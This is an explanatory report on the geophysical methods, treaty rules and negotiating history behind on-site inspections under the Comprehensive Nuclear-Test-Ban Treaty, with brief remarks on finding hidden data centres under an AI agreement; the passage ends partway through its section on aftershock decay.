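# Geophysical techniques in on-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and their lessons for an AI agreement

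## What an underground nuclear test leaves behind and how inspectors would look for it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it is still not in force. Once it is, a member state that suspects another of a secret test will be able to request an on-site inspection, a search of the suspected state's territory to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place. The search needs the approval of the Executive Council, the treaty's 51-member governing body, and may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. Because states moved nearly all their testing underground long ago, inspectors would rely heavily on geophysics, measuring vibration, gravity, magnetism and electrical resistance at the surface to work out what lies below. An international agreement to limit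 advanced AI would need some way of finding unreported data centres, and the same instruments are relevant to that search because a state could hide a data centre under a mountain.

### What the treaty bans and where it stands

Article I of the treaty, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids each party to set off a nuclear weapon for testing or to cause "any other nuclear explosion", and requires it to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. It sets no minimum yield. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, says the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Experiments that stop short of one remain legal, as do computer simulations. Their legality was contentious in the negotiations,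 as Xanthe Hall recalls in *30 years later* (2026), a history from IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons.

The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System to detect violations. This worldwide network of stations records seismic waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air (infrasound), and radioactive particles and gases. By July 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified and running, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), published by the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. The stations send their data to a central office, where computers pick signals out of the noise, match signals from different stations to a single event and calculate where and when it happened. Member states, rather than the office, decide whether anyone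 broke the treaty, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Research and Development* explained in 1998. That decision can be hard because earthquakes, mine blasts and mine collapses produce signals much like those of a small nuclear test.

Inspections are for events whose cause remains unclear after remote monitoring. Distant stations can detect that the ground shook and roughly locate the source without identifying the cause. Kimball concedes that at very low yields, the network may be unable to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or from an earthquake.

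None of the inspection machinery is available yet, because the treaty can enter into force only when all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, and nine have not. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the total to 179, with 188 signatures. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, so older lists show only eight missing states. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia, as a signatory, must still refrain from anything contrary to the treaty's object or purpose.

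The treaty's prospects have worsened since. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States should test again because others were doing so. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests under discussion were "non-critical explosions", the Arms Control Association reported in *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia also threatened to resume testing. Russia and China both deny American accusations of secret testing, which include an allegation that China set off a very low-yield explosion at Lop Nur, its former test site, in June 2020. Kimball calls the available seismic data inconclusive. An inspection might settle the dispute, but nobody can order one. In the meantime, Kimball proposes that the nuclear-armed states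 agree on voluntary transparency measures at their old test sites.

### From detonation to crater

Most of what inspectors would look for follows from how an explosion behaves in rock. *Underground Explosions* (Adushkin and Spivak, 2015) defines a contained explosion as one that barely deforms the surface and releases at most an insignificant seepage of radioactive gas. In the looser American usage, a test is contained if the radioactivity stays underground, even if the ground above it later sinks. The first contained test was Rainier, which released 1.7 kilotons in a Nevada tunnel in 1957 (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT).

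*Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1989) describes how an underground nuclear explosion forms a cavity in the rock. The device releases its energy within a microsecond, at temperatures of up to 100 million degrees Celsius. Within tens of milliseconds, about 70 tonnes of the nearest rock turns to vapour for each kiloton of yield, creating a bubble of high-pressure steam and gas that pushes the surrounding rock outward. The cavity stops growing after a few tenths of a second, when the pressure inside has dropped to roughly that exerted by the weight of the rock above.

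Meanwhile, a shock wave runs ahead of the cavity wall. It crushes and fractures the nearby rock. Farther out, the wave is weaker, so the rock only compresses and springs back, and the wave continues as an ordinary seismic wave that monitoring stations record. The rebound also helps seal in the explosion. Rock springing back toward the cavity locks together around it, like the stones of an arch, and the stress closes cracks through which gas might otherwise escape.

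After a few seconds, molten rock starts to collect at the bottom of the cavity, where it solidifies with most of the radioactive products inside it. The gas cools and its pressure falls until it can no longer hold up the roof, usually within hours but sometimes only after days or months. Rock then drops into the cavity and exposes a new roof higher up, which also drops, and the column of broken rock that builds up is called the rubble chimney. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, so the rubble may fill the space and stop the collapse. The collapse may also stop at a layer strong enough to bridge the gap, leaving an open space at the top of the chimney. Otherwise the chimney reaches the surface, and the ground sinks into a saucer-shaped crater.

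A state testing in secret would try to avoid leaving a crater, because one would make the inspectors' work easy. This is not especially difficult: American tunnel tests were deeper than containment required, and their chimneys normally stopped well short of the surface. Inspectors may therefore have to search under ground that looks untouched for a cavity that still stands or for a chimney. The chimney's open space may have moved far above the point of the explosion or spread among the gaps in the rubble.

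Other traces do not last. The damaged rock keeps settling for a while, and its small slips and falls cause aftershocks. Their number drops rapidly, according to CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques*, so inspectors would want seismometers in place at the very start. Steam condenses on the cold rubble, while other gases stay in the chimney at low pressure. Some of this gas may seep up through cracks and pores, helped by periods of low atmospheric pressure, and collect in the top layers of the soil, where inspectors can sample it.

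### How large the cavity is

Since the cavity stops growing when its gas can no longer push back the rock, some simple gas physics gives its size. A gas that expands without losing heat keeps the quantity P × V^γ constant, where P is its pressure, V its volume and γ a number that depends on the gas. The explosion starts with a volume of hot gas proportional to its yield W. It ends when P balances the overburden, whose weight is proportional to its average density ρ times the depth h. The final volume is then proportional to W / (ρh)^(1/γ), and the radius R to the cube root of that. Higgins and Butkovich developed a relation of this kind from the measured radii of 46 nuclear cavities in granite, salt, tuff (compacted volcanic ash) and alluvium (loose sediment):

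R = 100 × W^(1/3) / (ρh)^(1/(3γ))

Here R and h are in metres, W is in kilotons and ρ is in grams per cubic centimetre. The constant of 100 holds for silicate rocks, and γ is slightly above 1. For a 1-kiloton explosion at a depth of 200 metres, in rock of density 2.5 and with γ at 1.1, ρh is 500, the denominator is about 6.6, and the radius is about 15 metres. At 400 metres, the radius would be about 12 metres. Burying a device deeper shrinks the cavity only a little. The radius also grows slowly with yield, since doubling the radius requires eight times the yield.

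The Office of Technology Assessment gives a simpler rule for laying out tests in Nevada, which ignores depth and sets the cavity's radius at 55 feet times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. That makes 17 metres for 1 kiloton, which agrees well enough with the earlier estimate. The CTBTO, however, gives approximately 17 metres, depending on the rock, as the *diameter* of a 1-kiloton cavity at a depth of 200 metres. A cavity half as wide has an eighth of the volume, roughly 2,600 cubic metres instead of 20,000, so an inspector who planned a gravity survey around the smaller figure would expect a far fainter signal. Strong rock does limit a cavity's size somewhat, but the matching numbers suggest that someone wrote "diameter" for "radius", and the larger cavity is probably the better guide.

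Under the Nevada rules, testers buried a device at a depth of about 400 feet times the cube root of its yield in kilotons, and never at less than 600 feet, so a 1-kiloton device went down at least 183 metres. Inspectors looking for traces of such a test would be searching for a target about 30 metres across, under nearly 170 metres of rock, in an area that may cover 1,000 square kilometres.

### Shafts, cables and plugs

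The device also has to be put underground through a shaft or tunnel. For tests in vertical shafts, American crews lowered the device down a drilled hole with 50 to 250 measurement cables, then filled the hole with gravel, sand and plugs of gypsum concrete or epoxy. Tunnel tests left much more behind. A pipe ran 1,000 feet or more from the device to a chamber full of equipment, widening from a few inches to about ten feet. An access tunnel ran beside it, and the route had heavy metal closures, one of which weighed 40 tons, and plugs of grout or concrete 10 to 30 feet thick. Crews built all this to expose the equipment to radiation and then recover it. A secret tester could do without most of it, but would still need a hole, some wiring and material to plug the hole.

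Tunnels, rubble, groundwater and buried metal all differ from intact rock in some property that an instrument at the surface can measure. An air-filled tunnel has almost no density, so gravity is very slightly weaker above it than above solid rock. It also blocks electric current and scatters seismic waves. Rubble is lighter than intact rock, and vibrations travel through it more slowly. Groundwater usually conducts electricity much better than dry rock does, so an electrical survey may detect that an explosion has shifted the water table even where it does not detect the cavity. Iron and steel distort the Earth's magnetic field. Copper wire does not, but it conducts so well that electrical methods can detect it if it is close enough to the surface.

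### From an anomaly to proof

In geophysics, an anomaly is a measured departure from the expected background. Its cause may or may not matter to the inspection. Whether a buried object produces a measurable anomaly depends partly on the method's depth of investigation, the greatest depth from which it still yields useful information. This depth varies widely between methods. Shallow techniques help to identify man-made objects and deeper ones help to characterise the suspected site of the explosion, according to *Current Status and Future Development of Geophysical Techniques for CTBT On-site Inspections* (2016). The object's size also matters. A steel pipe that is easy to detect under a metre of soil will be undetectable under 170 metres of rock, but a cavity at that depth might still be detectable.

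A false positive is an anomaly that looks like a trace of a nuclear test but comes from something else. Better instruments do not eliminate false positives. If an inspection area in limestone country contained one explosion cavity and forty natural caves, each about as wide as the cavity from a 1-kiloton explosion, a perfect gravity survey would find forty-one anomalies, and forty of them would be false positives.

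Finding a cavity would not prove that a nuclear test took place, because chemical explosives also break rock, open cavities and set off aftershocks. According to Adushkin and Spivak, Soviet engineers preparing for their first underground nuclear test fired chemical charges of 190 and 600 tonnes in a mountain in Kyrgyzstan, then another 600 tonnes in a tunnel next to the one meant for the nuclear device, to find out how deep to bury it. The nuclear test, in October 1961, had a yield of 1.2 kilotons, twice that of the larger charges. Gravity meters detect missing mass and seismometers detect motion, and neither reading depends on whether the explosive was chemical or nuclear. Inspectors would also have to determine when the explosion happened, because states conducted more than 1,500 underground tests after 1963, and a survey of an old test site could easily find the remains of one that was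 legal at the time.

Both chemical and nuclear explosions break rock, but only nuclear ones leave radioactive atoms. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces radioactive xenon, including xenon-133, half of which decays about every five days. Neutrons from the explosion also turn some of the calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days. Xenon and argon are noble gases, which hardly react with anything, so they can travel up through cracked rock while most of the other products stay trapped in the melted rock once it solidifies. The short half-lives of these isotopes also help inspectors date the explosion, since any left by a Cold War test would have decayed by now.

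Nuclear reactors and plants that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, and cosmic rays create a little argon-37 in ordinary soil, so inspectors have to consider the amounts and proportions of the gases they find. Finding no gas is only weak evidence that no test took place, because deep burial, porous rock and good plugs all keep gas from reaching the surface. The American Baneberry test of 1970 vented so badly that its radioactive material could be tracked as far as the Canadian border. The United States then stopped testing for seven months and rewrote its procedures, and any competent tester since could have learned from that experience.

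Drilling into the melt would give a firmer answer, but inspectors must first know where to drill. The CTBTO describes drilling as the final technique, typically used once other methods have located a possible explosion cavity, and finding that cavity is the main way geophysics can help an inspection. For the alleged Lop Nur test, finding the cavity and drilling into it may be the only option left. More than sixty half-lives of argon-37 have passed since June 2020, so none of that gas remains to sample. Inspectors who went there now would have to distinguish one small cavity from the remains of China's earlier tests before drilling.

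## What the treaty allows inspectors to measure, and when

Article IV of the treaty and Part II of its Protocol, a technical annex with the same legal force, set the rules for inspections. They specify who may request an inspection, how many votes it needs, which instruments the team may use at each stage and what the inspected state may keep hidden. Most geophysical methods are allowed only in the later stages. Inspectors may listen for aftershocks as soon as they start work, but they may have to wait four weeks from the inspection's approval before using any instrument suited to finding a cavity.

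Many of the rules are hard to understand without knowing what diplomats argued about when they negotiated the treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. The United States, Britain and France wanted inspectors to arrive fast, before evidence disappeared. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspections to be rare, and China in particular feared espionage. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the talks, describes how experts spent the first two years discussing what an explosion leaves behind, while governments put off the political questions. Inspections were the last issue settled, according to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (ACRONYM, 1997), a report from a consortium of British organisations that followed the negotiations.

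### What a request must contain

An inspection may be used only to clarify whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion and, where possible, to gather facts that could help identify the violator. The request must give the event's estimated time, position and depth, with margins of error, and include all the data behind the suspicion and a map of the proposed inspection area. That area must be a single piece of ground no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres long in any direction. FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, an American commentary on the Protocol, explains that a state therefore cannot use one request to search several separate places, or a strip one kilometre wide and a thousand long.

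The data may come from the International Monitoring System, from "national technical means" (a state's own satellites, seismometers and other detection equipment), or from both. Whether to admit national technical means was one of the most bitter disputes of the talks. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude them, arguing that only a few rich states had such equipment, so everyone else would have to take the evidence on trust, and that a treaty that accepted it would help to legitimise spying. The United States replied that a state planning to cheat could work out its odds of evading a public network and design a test to match, but could not do the same for sensors it knew nothing about. The US government also faced pressure at home, where the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had hinted that they would not certify the treaty as verifiable to the Senate unless they could use their own data.

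France proposed to admit both national data and data from the shared network but give them different weight, and South Africa wanted the new organisation to evaluate national data itself. The United States rejected both ideas and called the issue a "treaty breaker". Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, eventually wrote a text that admits any relevant technical information obtained in line with "generally recognized principles of international law". The Russians took this to exclude espionage. ACRONYM still expected data from the shared network to persuade the Council more readily, because more states would regard it as objective. That would make it harder to persuade the Council to act on a request about the alleged test at Lop Nur if the available seismic data are inconclusive, because the accuser would have to rely on evidence that many Council members could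 not check.

Some states also wanted to require the accuser to consult the accused before the Council considered a request. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) lists India, Israel and Pakistan among them. Opponents worried that the evidence would fade during long talks. Under the final wording, states "should, whenever possible" try to clear the matter up first, but they keep the right to request an inspection at any time. An accuser that skips consultation has to explain why. What counts as "possible" remains vague. A working group of the treaty's signatories started drafting consultation procedures in 2002, then shelved them a year later.

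### Thirty votes in four days

Once a request arrives, the organisation's director-general has six hours to pass it to the accused state and must immediately ask that state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. The accusing and accused states may join the debate but may not vote.

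The number 30 came out of a long argument over what negotiators called red-light and green-light procedures. A red-light procedure lets an inspection go ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, while a green-light procedure requires the Council to vote for it. The United States preferred a red-light procedure because it expected Council debates to give the suspect time to destroy evidence. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and several non-aligned countries wanted a green-light procedure with a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. They feared that hostile governments would otherwise use inspections for political harassment or to look around military bases.

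Australia and Iran, which had each written a complete draft treaty, surprised other delegations by proposing much the same compromise, with a red light for a short first phase and a green light for a longer, more intrusive second phase. They differed over requests based only on national intelligence. Australia would have required a green light for these from the outset, while Iran would not have accepted them.

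Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 instead required a green light from the start, but only by a simple majority, which is 26 votes. The United States signalled that it could accept this, but China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, objected. He argued that the treaty reserved simple majorities for matters of procedure, and that sending inspectors into a country was plainly a matter of substance, which needed two-thirds, or 34 votes. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths. The United States held out until August, when Sha made clear that China would not sign without a concession, and the two governments settled on 30 votes. By then Ramaker had declared the negotiations over, so he presented the change as one of several "procedural" modifications. ACRONYM calls it the only substantive amendment to his June draft.

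The United States did get a strict timetable. The secretariat starts preparing as soon as a request is in order, without waiting for the vote, because the team must reach the inspected state within six days of the request. The host may check at the point of entry that the equipment is approved and certified, but it must normally bring the team to the inspection area within 36 hours. Work must begin within 72 hours of arrival. At the latest, then, it begins nine days after the request, when about 30 per cent of the xenon-133 present on the day of the request would remain. Any time the accuser spent preparing its case would leave less xenon to detect.

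The treaty also limits the team to 40 members in the country at once, including interpreters and aircrew, except during drilling. No member may be a national of the accusing or the accused state. In the largest permitted inspection area, a full team would have 25 square kilometres per member.

### Eight groups of techniques, in order

Paragraph 69 of the Protocol lists what inspectors may do, and paragraph 70 determines when they may do it.

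| Paragraph 69 | Technique | When the team may use it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Position finding, from the air and on the ground | From the start |
| (b) | Visual observation, photography, video and imaging in several wavelengths, including infrared | From the start |
| (c) | Measurement of radioactivity by its gamma rays | From the start |
| (d) | Sampling of solids, liquids and gases | From the start |
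| (e) | Passive seismic monitoring for aftershocks | From the start |
| (f) | Resonance seismometry and active seismic surveys, to find cavities and rubble | In the continuation period |
| (g) | Magnetic and gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar and electrical conductivity measurements | In the continuation period |
| (h) | Drilling for radioactive samples | After a separate Council vote |

The initial period lasts up to 25 days from the Council's approval, and aftershock monitoring is the only geophysical method inspectors may use during it. This monitoring is passive, meaning that the seismometers only record existing vibrations, whereas in an active survey the team makes its own and studies how they travel through the ground.

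The order reflects how long each trace lasts. During the negotiations, John Zucca, a member of the American delegation, led a group of experts who sorted the traces of a nuclear test by urgency. Johnson reports that they expected aftershocks, radioactive xenon and signs of human activity, such as roads and debris, to vanish soon or be easy for a state to conceal quickly. Inspectors could look later for cavities, rubble, craters, argon and changes in the water table. The United States used this distinction to propose phased inspections, first with three phases and later with two. It argued that phases would get inspectors in early while limiting cost, intrusion and the scope for abuse. Some governments doubted that the short-lived evidence mattered so much. If they were right, there was much less reason to hurry.

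Another reason for the order is that Article IV requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive procedures wherever possible. Gravity and radar surveys can be intrusive because a survey that can find a cavity may also find a bunker. A state with military tunnels in the inspection area has good reason to want the search narrowed before inspectors map what is underground.

The team must send the Council a progress report by the end of the initial period. The inspection then enters the continuation period unless at least 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop it. This is a red light, so the treaty reverses the order that Australia and Iran had proposed. The accuser needs the most support at the beginning, when there is least evidence, and the later, more intrusive phase goes ahead by default. If 30 members approved an inspection and the other 21 opposed it, the opponents would have to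 win over five of the 30 to end it at this stage. This is good for geophysicists, because the methods in (f) and (g) need no new majority in their favour.

Time is a bigger problem for the inspectors. An inspection may last 60 days, counted from its approval rather than from the team's arrival. If the team reports on the 25th day and the Council takes its full 72 hours, active surveys can begin on the 28th day, leaving 32 days. To survey all of a 1,000-square-kilometre area in that time, the team would have to cover 31 square kilometres a day. It therefore depends on aftershocks, photographs and radiation measurements to narrow the search area first.

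The team could also report early, since the 25 days are only a maximum. A report on the tenth day would make the active methods available by the thirteenth, alongside all the earlier techniques. But the team would then have less evidence to persuade the Council not to stop the inspection. Waiting until the last day could leave a gap, because paragraph 70 allows techniques (a) to (e) for up to 25 days and (a) to (g) once the continuation is approved. Read literally, it allows none in the days between.

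If 60 days are too few, the team may ask the Council for up to 70 more, for a maximum of 130. It must name the techniques it plans to use in the extra time, and 26 Council members must agree. Drilling needs the same majority in a separate vote, although the team may propose it at any point in the inspection. The Council has 72 hours to decide on either request. If the team decides during the continuation period that its work is done, it can recommend ending the inspection, and the Council can reject that recommendation only by a two-thirds majority.

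### What inspectors may do from the air

The team has a right to one overflight of the inspection area for orientation, lasting no more than 12 hours in total. It may bring binoculars, video cameras, hand-held still cameras and passive location-finding equipment. A helicopter flying at 100 kilometres an hour for the full 12 hours would cover 1,200 kilometres, enough to cross the largest inspection area along lines about 800 metres apart. At that spacing, the team could spot roads, drilling rigs and craters.

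Further flights need the inspected state's agreement. These are the only flights on which inspectors may use infrared and other multispectral cameras, gamma-ray detectors and magnetic sensors. The safer reading of the Protocol is that gravity, radar and electrical surveys have to take place on the ground. Paragraph 69(g) lists magnetic, gravity, radar and electrical measurements "at the surface and from the air, as appropriate", which seems to allow all of them from the air. But paragraph 69 also makes every technique subject to the rules on overflights, and the only geophysical method in paragraph 80's equipment list is magnetic field mapping.

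Even magnetic flights must wait for the continuation period, because magnetic mapping falls under paragraph 69(g). Infrared and gamma-ray flights are allowed in the initial period if the host consents. A host can therefore legally prevent a fast survey of its territory by allowing the first flight and refusing the rest.

The host may also supply its own aircraft and crew, and two of its representatives may travel with the four inspectors allowed on board. Over sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection, it may limit the altitude, the number of passes, the time spent hovering and the types of measurement. In exceptional cases it may forbid flights over such sites if it gives a reasonable justification. If this hinders the inspection, the host must make every reasonable effort to offer inspectors another way to get what they need. No flight may go higher than 1,500 metres above the ground.

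### What the inspected state may protect

Managed access is the set of rules that lets the inspected state protect unrelated secrets while helping inspectors fulfil their mandate. Many of the negotiators already knew it from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments had finished shortly before the test-ban talks began. Johnson describes how American policy reversed during those earlier negotiations. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and some observers thought it did so only because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he would accept, American defence and intelligence officials had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their sites, and by 1991 the United States had retreated to a much weaker proposal. An Australian compromise, which included British ideas for managed access, saved short-notice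 inspections.

In the test-ban talks, Israel and Russia pressed hardest to protect sensitive sites. Israel worried mainly that hostile neighbours would use an inspection to get into its secret facilities. The final rules met some but not all of the two countries' concerns.

The treaty allows the inspected state to cover sensitive equipment and to keep photographs of places unrelated to the inspection. The state may also limit radiation measurements and sample analysis to showing whether relevant substances are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance and may not use these protections to conceal a violation.

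The inspected state's strongest protection is its right to declare restricted-access sites. Each site may cover at most 4 square kilometres, and all of them together at most 50. That is 5 per cent of the largest permitted inspection area, which is 1,000 square kilometres. The same limit applies to smaller areas, so the state could restrict half of a 100-square-kilometre inspection area. Sites need to be only 20 metres apart, so a state could cover most of a valley with them and leave narrow strips for the inspectors. It can also wait to see where the search is heading, because it does not have to declare a site until the team asks to go there.

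Inspectors may still place instruments right up to the boundary of a restricted-access site and look at all the open ground inside. They must first try to do their work from outside. If they show credibly that they cannot, and that they need to enter to fulfil their mandate, then under the Protocol some members of the team "shall be granted access" for specific tasks. The two sides negotiate the details, and the host may cover up unrelated equipment beforehand.

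The practical value of this right is uncertain, because paragraph 88 gives the inspected state the final decision on any access, "taking into account its obligations under this Treaty". In FAS's reading, a state that refuses entry must still demonstrate its compliance some other way. The inspection team must describe in its report how much access it received, so a refusal at least goes on record.

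Refusal of access would greatly hinder a geophysical survey. The centre of a square site of 4 square kilometres is one kilometre from the nearest boundary. If a state had fired a 1-kiloton device there at a depth of 183 metres, the minimum under the old Nevada rules, a gravity meter at the boundary would register less than 1 per cent of the signal directly above the cavity. Inspectors working up to the boundary can usefully collect gas or record aftershocks, because gas and seismic waves can travel that far, but gravity measurements there are a poor substitute for measurements inside the site.

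Inspectors may not enter a building until the continuation period, unless it contains the entrance to a mine, another excavation or a large cavern that they cannot reach any other way. They may pass through such a building from the start of the inspection, along a route the host chooses, but may not inspect it. Otherwise, a state could delay access to a tunnel for weeks by building a shed over its entrance. A search for an underground data centre would need a similar rule. In the continuation period, the team may enter other buildings if it shows that it needs to enter them and cannot do the work from outside. Here too, the host may impose restrictions and, in exceptional cases, refuse access.

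### Why a new technique would need every state's consent

Paragraph 60(e) limits the inspection team to the techniques listed in paragraph 69, however useful another might be. Muon imaging, for example, can reveal voids by counting the cosmic-ray particles that pass through rock, but it is not on the list.

Adding a new technique would be very hard because it requires a full amendment to the treaty, even if everyone agrees that it is a technical matter. Article VII has a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes, under which a change recommended by the Council takes effect if no member state objects within 90 days. However, this procedure covers only Parts I and III of the Protocol and its two annexes, and the inspection rules are all in Part II. For a full amendment, a majority of member states must first support holding a conference. There, a majority of all member states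 must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment before it enters into force, so one slow parliament can delay it for years.

The monitoring network is hardly more flexible. Article IV, paragraph 23 requires the full amendment procedure for any new monitoring technology and allows the simplified procedure only for changes to stations and their details. ACRONYM suggested in 1997 that the Council could add satellites or other technologies to the network without an amendment conference, but that appears to conflict with paragraph 23.

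Better versions of the listed techniques should be easier to introduce. The member states approve the equipment list separately, at their first conference, and the Council can approve changes to the operational manual. A more sensitive gravity meter, for example, should not need an amendment, because it uses a technique already on the treaty's list.

A closed list appeals to governments that fear espionage because they know in advance what kinds of measurement they are agreeing to. However, it limits inspectors to methods that negotiators listed in the 1990s. The list is still broad, since 69(f) and (g) together cover most of the standard ways of looking underground from the surface.

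### Who decides what the findings mean

Inspectors report facts and do not rule on whether anyone broke the treaty. Their report describes what they did, what they found and how much the inspected state cooperated, and it may include the observations of inspectors who disagree. The inspected state sees a draft and has 48 hours to comment. The director-general then sends the report to all member states, and the Council considers whether a violation occurred.

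Chalmers and Wingo contrast this with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members can turn to an international secretariat for help in judging compliance. Members of the test ban treaty have to draw their own conclusions, and many have little expertise in reading a gravity map. Any decision to remedy a violation takes a two-thirds majority, which in the Council means 34 votes, so it is easier to get a search approved than to get the Council to act on the findings. The conference of all member states can suspend a violator's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures in line with international law. It can also take the matter to the United Nations, and so can the Council in urgent cases.

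The Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it may make the accuser pay for the secretariat's preparations. It may also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections, or to sit on the Council, for a period it chooses. These penalties do not apply to an honest request that turns up nothing.

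Too few inspection requests may be a greater danger than too many. Chalmers and Wingo cite a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study to support their view that an inspection would very probably detect evidence of a nuclear explosion with a yield above about 100 tons. According to the same study, however, the Council might demand so much evidence beforehand that no inspection would ever take place.

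## Seismic methods for locating a test and its cavity

Aftershocks, the small tremors from settling rock, will usually be the inspectors' first geophysical evidence, because the treaty allows no other geophysical method in the initial period. They can show the team where to look. In the continuation period, the team can send its own vibrations into the ground and use the echoes and delays to search for the cavity. It may also try resonance seismometry, in which it looks for a cavity's effect on seismic waves from other sources. The physics of aftershock monitoring and active surveys is well established, but the evidence for resonance seismometry is still limited.

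### Recording aftershocks

The aftershocks of a small test are very weak. In 1993 American scientists set off about 1 kiloton of chemical explosive in Nevada, which produced a magnitude of 4.0 (Ford and Labak, *An Explosion Aftershock Model with Application to On-Site Inspection*). The inspectors' network has to detect events as small as magnitude −2 (Labak, Arndt and Villagran, 2009, *Seismic aftershock monitoring for on-site inspection purposes*). Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in ground motion, so at the same distance an aftershock of magnitude −2 moves the ground a millionth as much as that explosion did. Inspectors can record such a weak aftershock only from a few kilometres away.

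They do so with mini-arrays, each made up of a central seismometer that records motion in three directions and three simpler ones about 100 metres away that record only vertical motion. A wave from below crosses all four within a few hundredths of a second, in an order that depends on where it came from, while a gust of wind shakes each sensor differently. *Detection capability of 3-component seismic stations and tripartite mini-arrays* (Labák, Joswig and colleagues, 2005) describes a test of the design at a Slovak military range, using 38 buried charges of 75 grams to 2 kilograms. A mini-array detected the smallest charge from up to 2.5 kilometres away, compared with at most 1 kilometre for a single station, so it covers about six times the area.

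The CTBTO plans for about 40 mini-arrays. Spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, they would be 5 kilometres apart, and some places would be 3.5 kilometres from the nearest one. It makes more sense to cluster them around the epicentre estimated by distant stations and place fewer elsewhere. Häfner, Joswig and Walter (2025), in *Locating aftershocks using sparse PSM networks*, put the full network at about 50 arrays but concede that difficult terrain and lack of time may rule it out. They argue that a smaller network with well-chosen sites can still find the weakest aftershocks. Choosing good sites also takes time, and the team in the 2014 exercise near the Dead Sea had to trade careful siting against speed.

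Next, the team has to find the aftershocks in the recordings. Earthquake observatories often use an automatic trigger, which compares the average signal over a short interval with the average over a longer one. Such triggers are likely to fail in complex noise, according to *Automatized localization of induced geothermal seismicity using robust time-domain array processing*, a paper on tremors near geothermal plants. With the CTBTO's software, which Joswig, Walter and Häfner describe in *Forensic Seismology for On-Site Inspection and Basic Research*, analysts instead look through images of how the vibration at each frequency changes over time. Häfner and colleagues have added an image-recognition program that does not need a large set of training examples, which is useful because few recordings of nuclear aftershocks exist.

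For each event, the analyst marks when the waves arrived. P waves, which compress and stretch the rock, travel faster than S waves, which shear it sideways, so the gap between them grows with distance:

distance = gap × (v_P × v_S) / (v_P − v_S)

If P waves travel at 5 kilometres per second and S waves at 3, a gap of 0.4 seconds between their arrivals puts the event 3 kilometres away. The order in which the wave reached the four sensors shows which direction it came from. One mini-array can therefore locate the event roughly, and several together can locate it much more accurately.

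The accuracy of the result depends on the velocity model, the team's estimate of how fast waves travel through the local rock. If the true speeds are 10 per cent lower than in the example, the event is 2.7 kilometres away, 300 metres closer than estimated. Marking the S wave 0.02 seconds late adds another 150 metres to the error. Errors in the station data also affect the result. A seismometer 50 metres from its recorded position can shift a P-wave arrival by 0.01 seconds, and one on a ridge 300 metres above its neighbours may receive the wave 0.06 seconds later than a flat model predicts. Koivisto, Rowlands and colleagues report that the CTBTO has adapted its software to mountainous ground.

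Arrays on all sides of the event help because a uniform velocity error then largely cancels out in the map position, though much less in the depth. An active survey would measure the velocities directly but is not yet legal, so the team has to start with geological maps and whatever local recordings it can get. Häfner and colleagues aim for a location within a few hundred metres. A circle with a radius of 300 metres covers less than 0.3 square kilometres, a tiny fraction of the largest permitted inspection area.

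The team also has to decide what caused the events, because a network this sensitive will record many natural earthquakes. At the Nevada test site, the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more within 10 kilometres of a given point is about 0.5 per cent a month, according to *The observed inefficiency of explosions to produce large aftershocks* (Ford and Walter, 2023). Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit decrease in magnitude. If that holds down to magnitude −2, inspectors would record around 500 natural events a month within the same circle. Most would be scattered and several kilometres deep, whereas the aftershocks of a test cluster around one shallow point and become less frequent each day.

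### How quickly the aftershocks fade

Seismologists describe the decline with the modified Omori law:

n(t) = K / (c + t)^p

Here n is the number of aftershocks per day and t is the time in days since the main event. K measures how productive the sequence is, p measures how steeply the rate declines, and c is a small constant that keeps the formula finite at t = 0. If p is 1 and c is negligible, the rate is K/t, so it falls to a tenth of its day-1 value by day 10 and to a hundredth by day 100.

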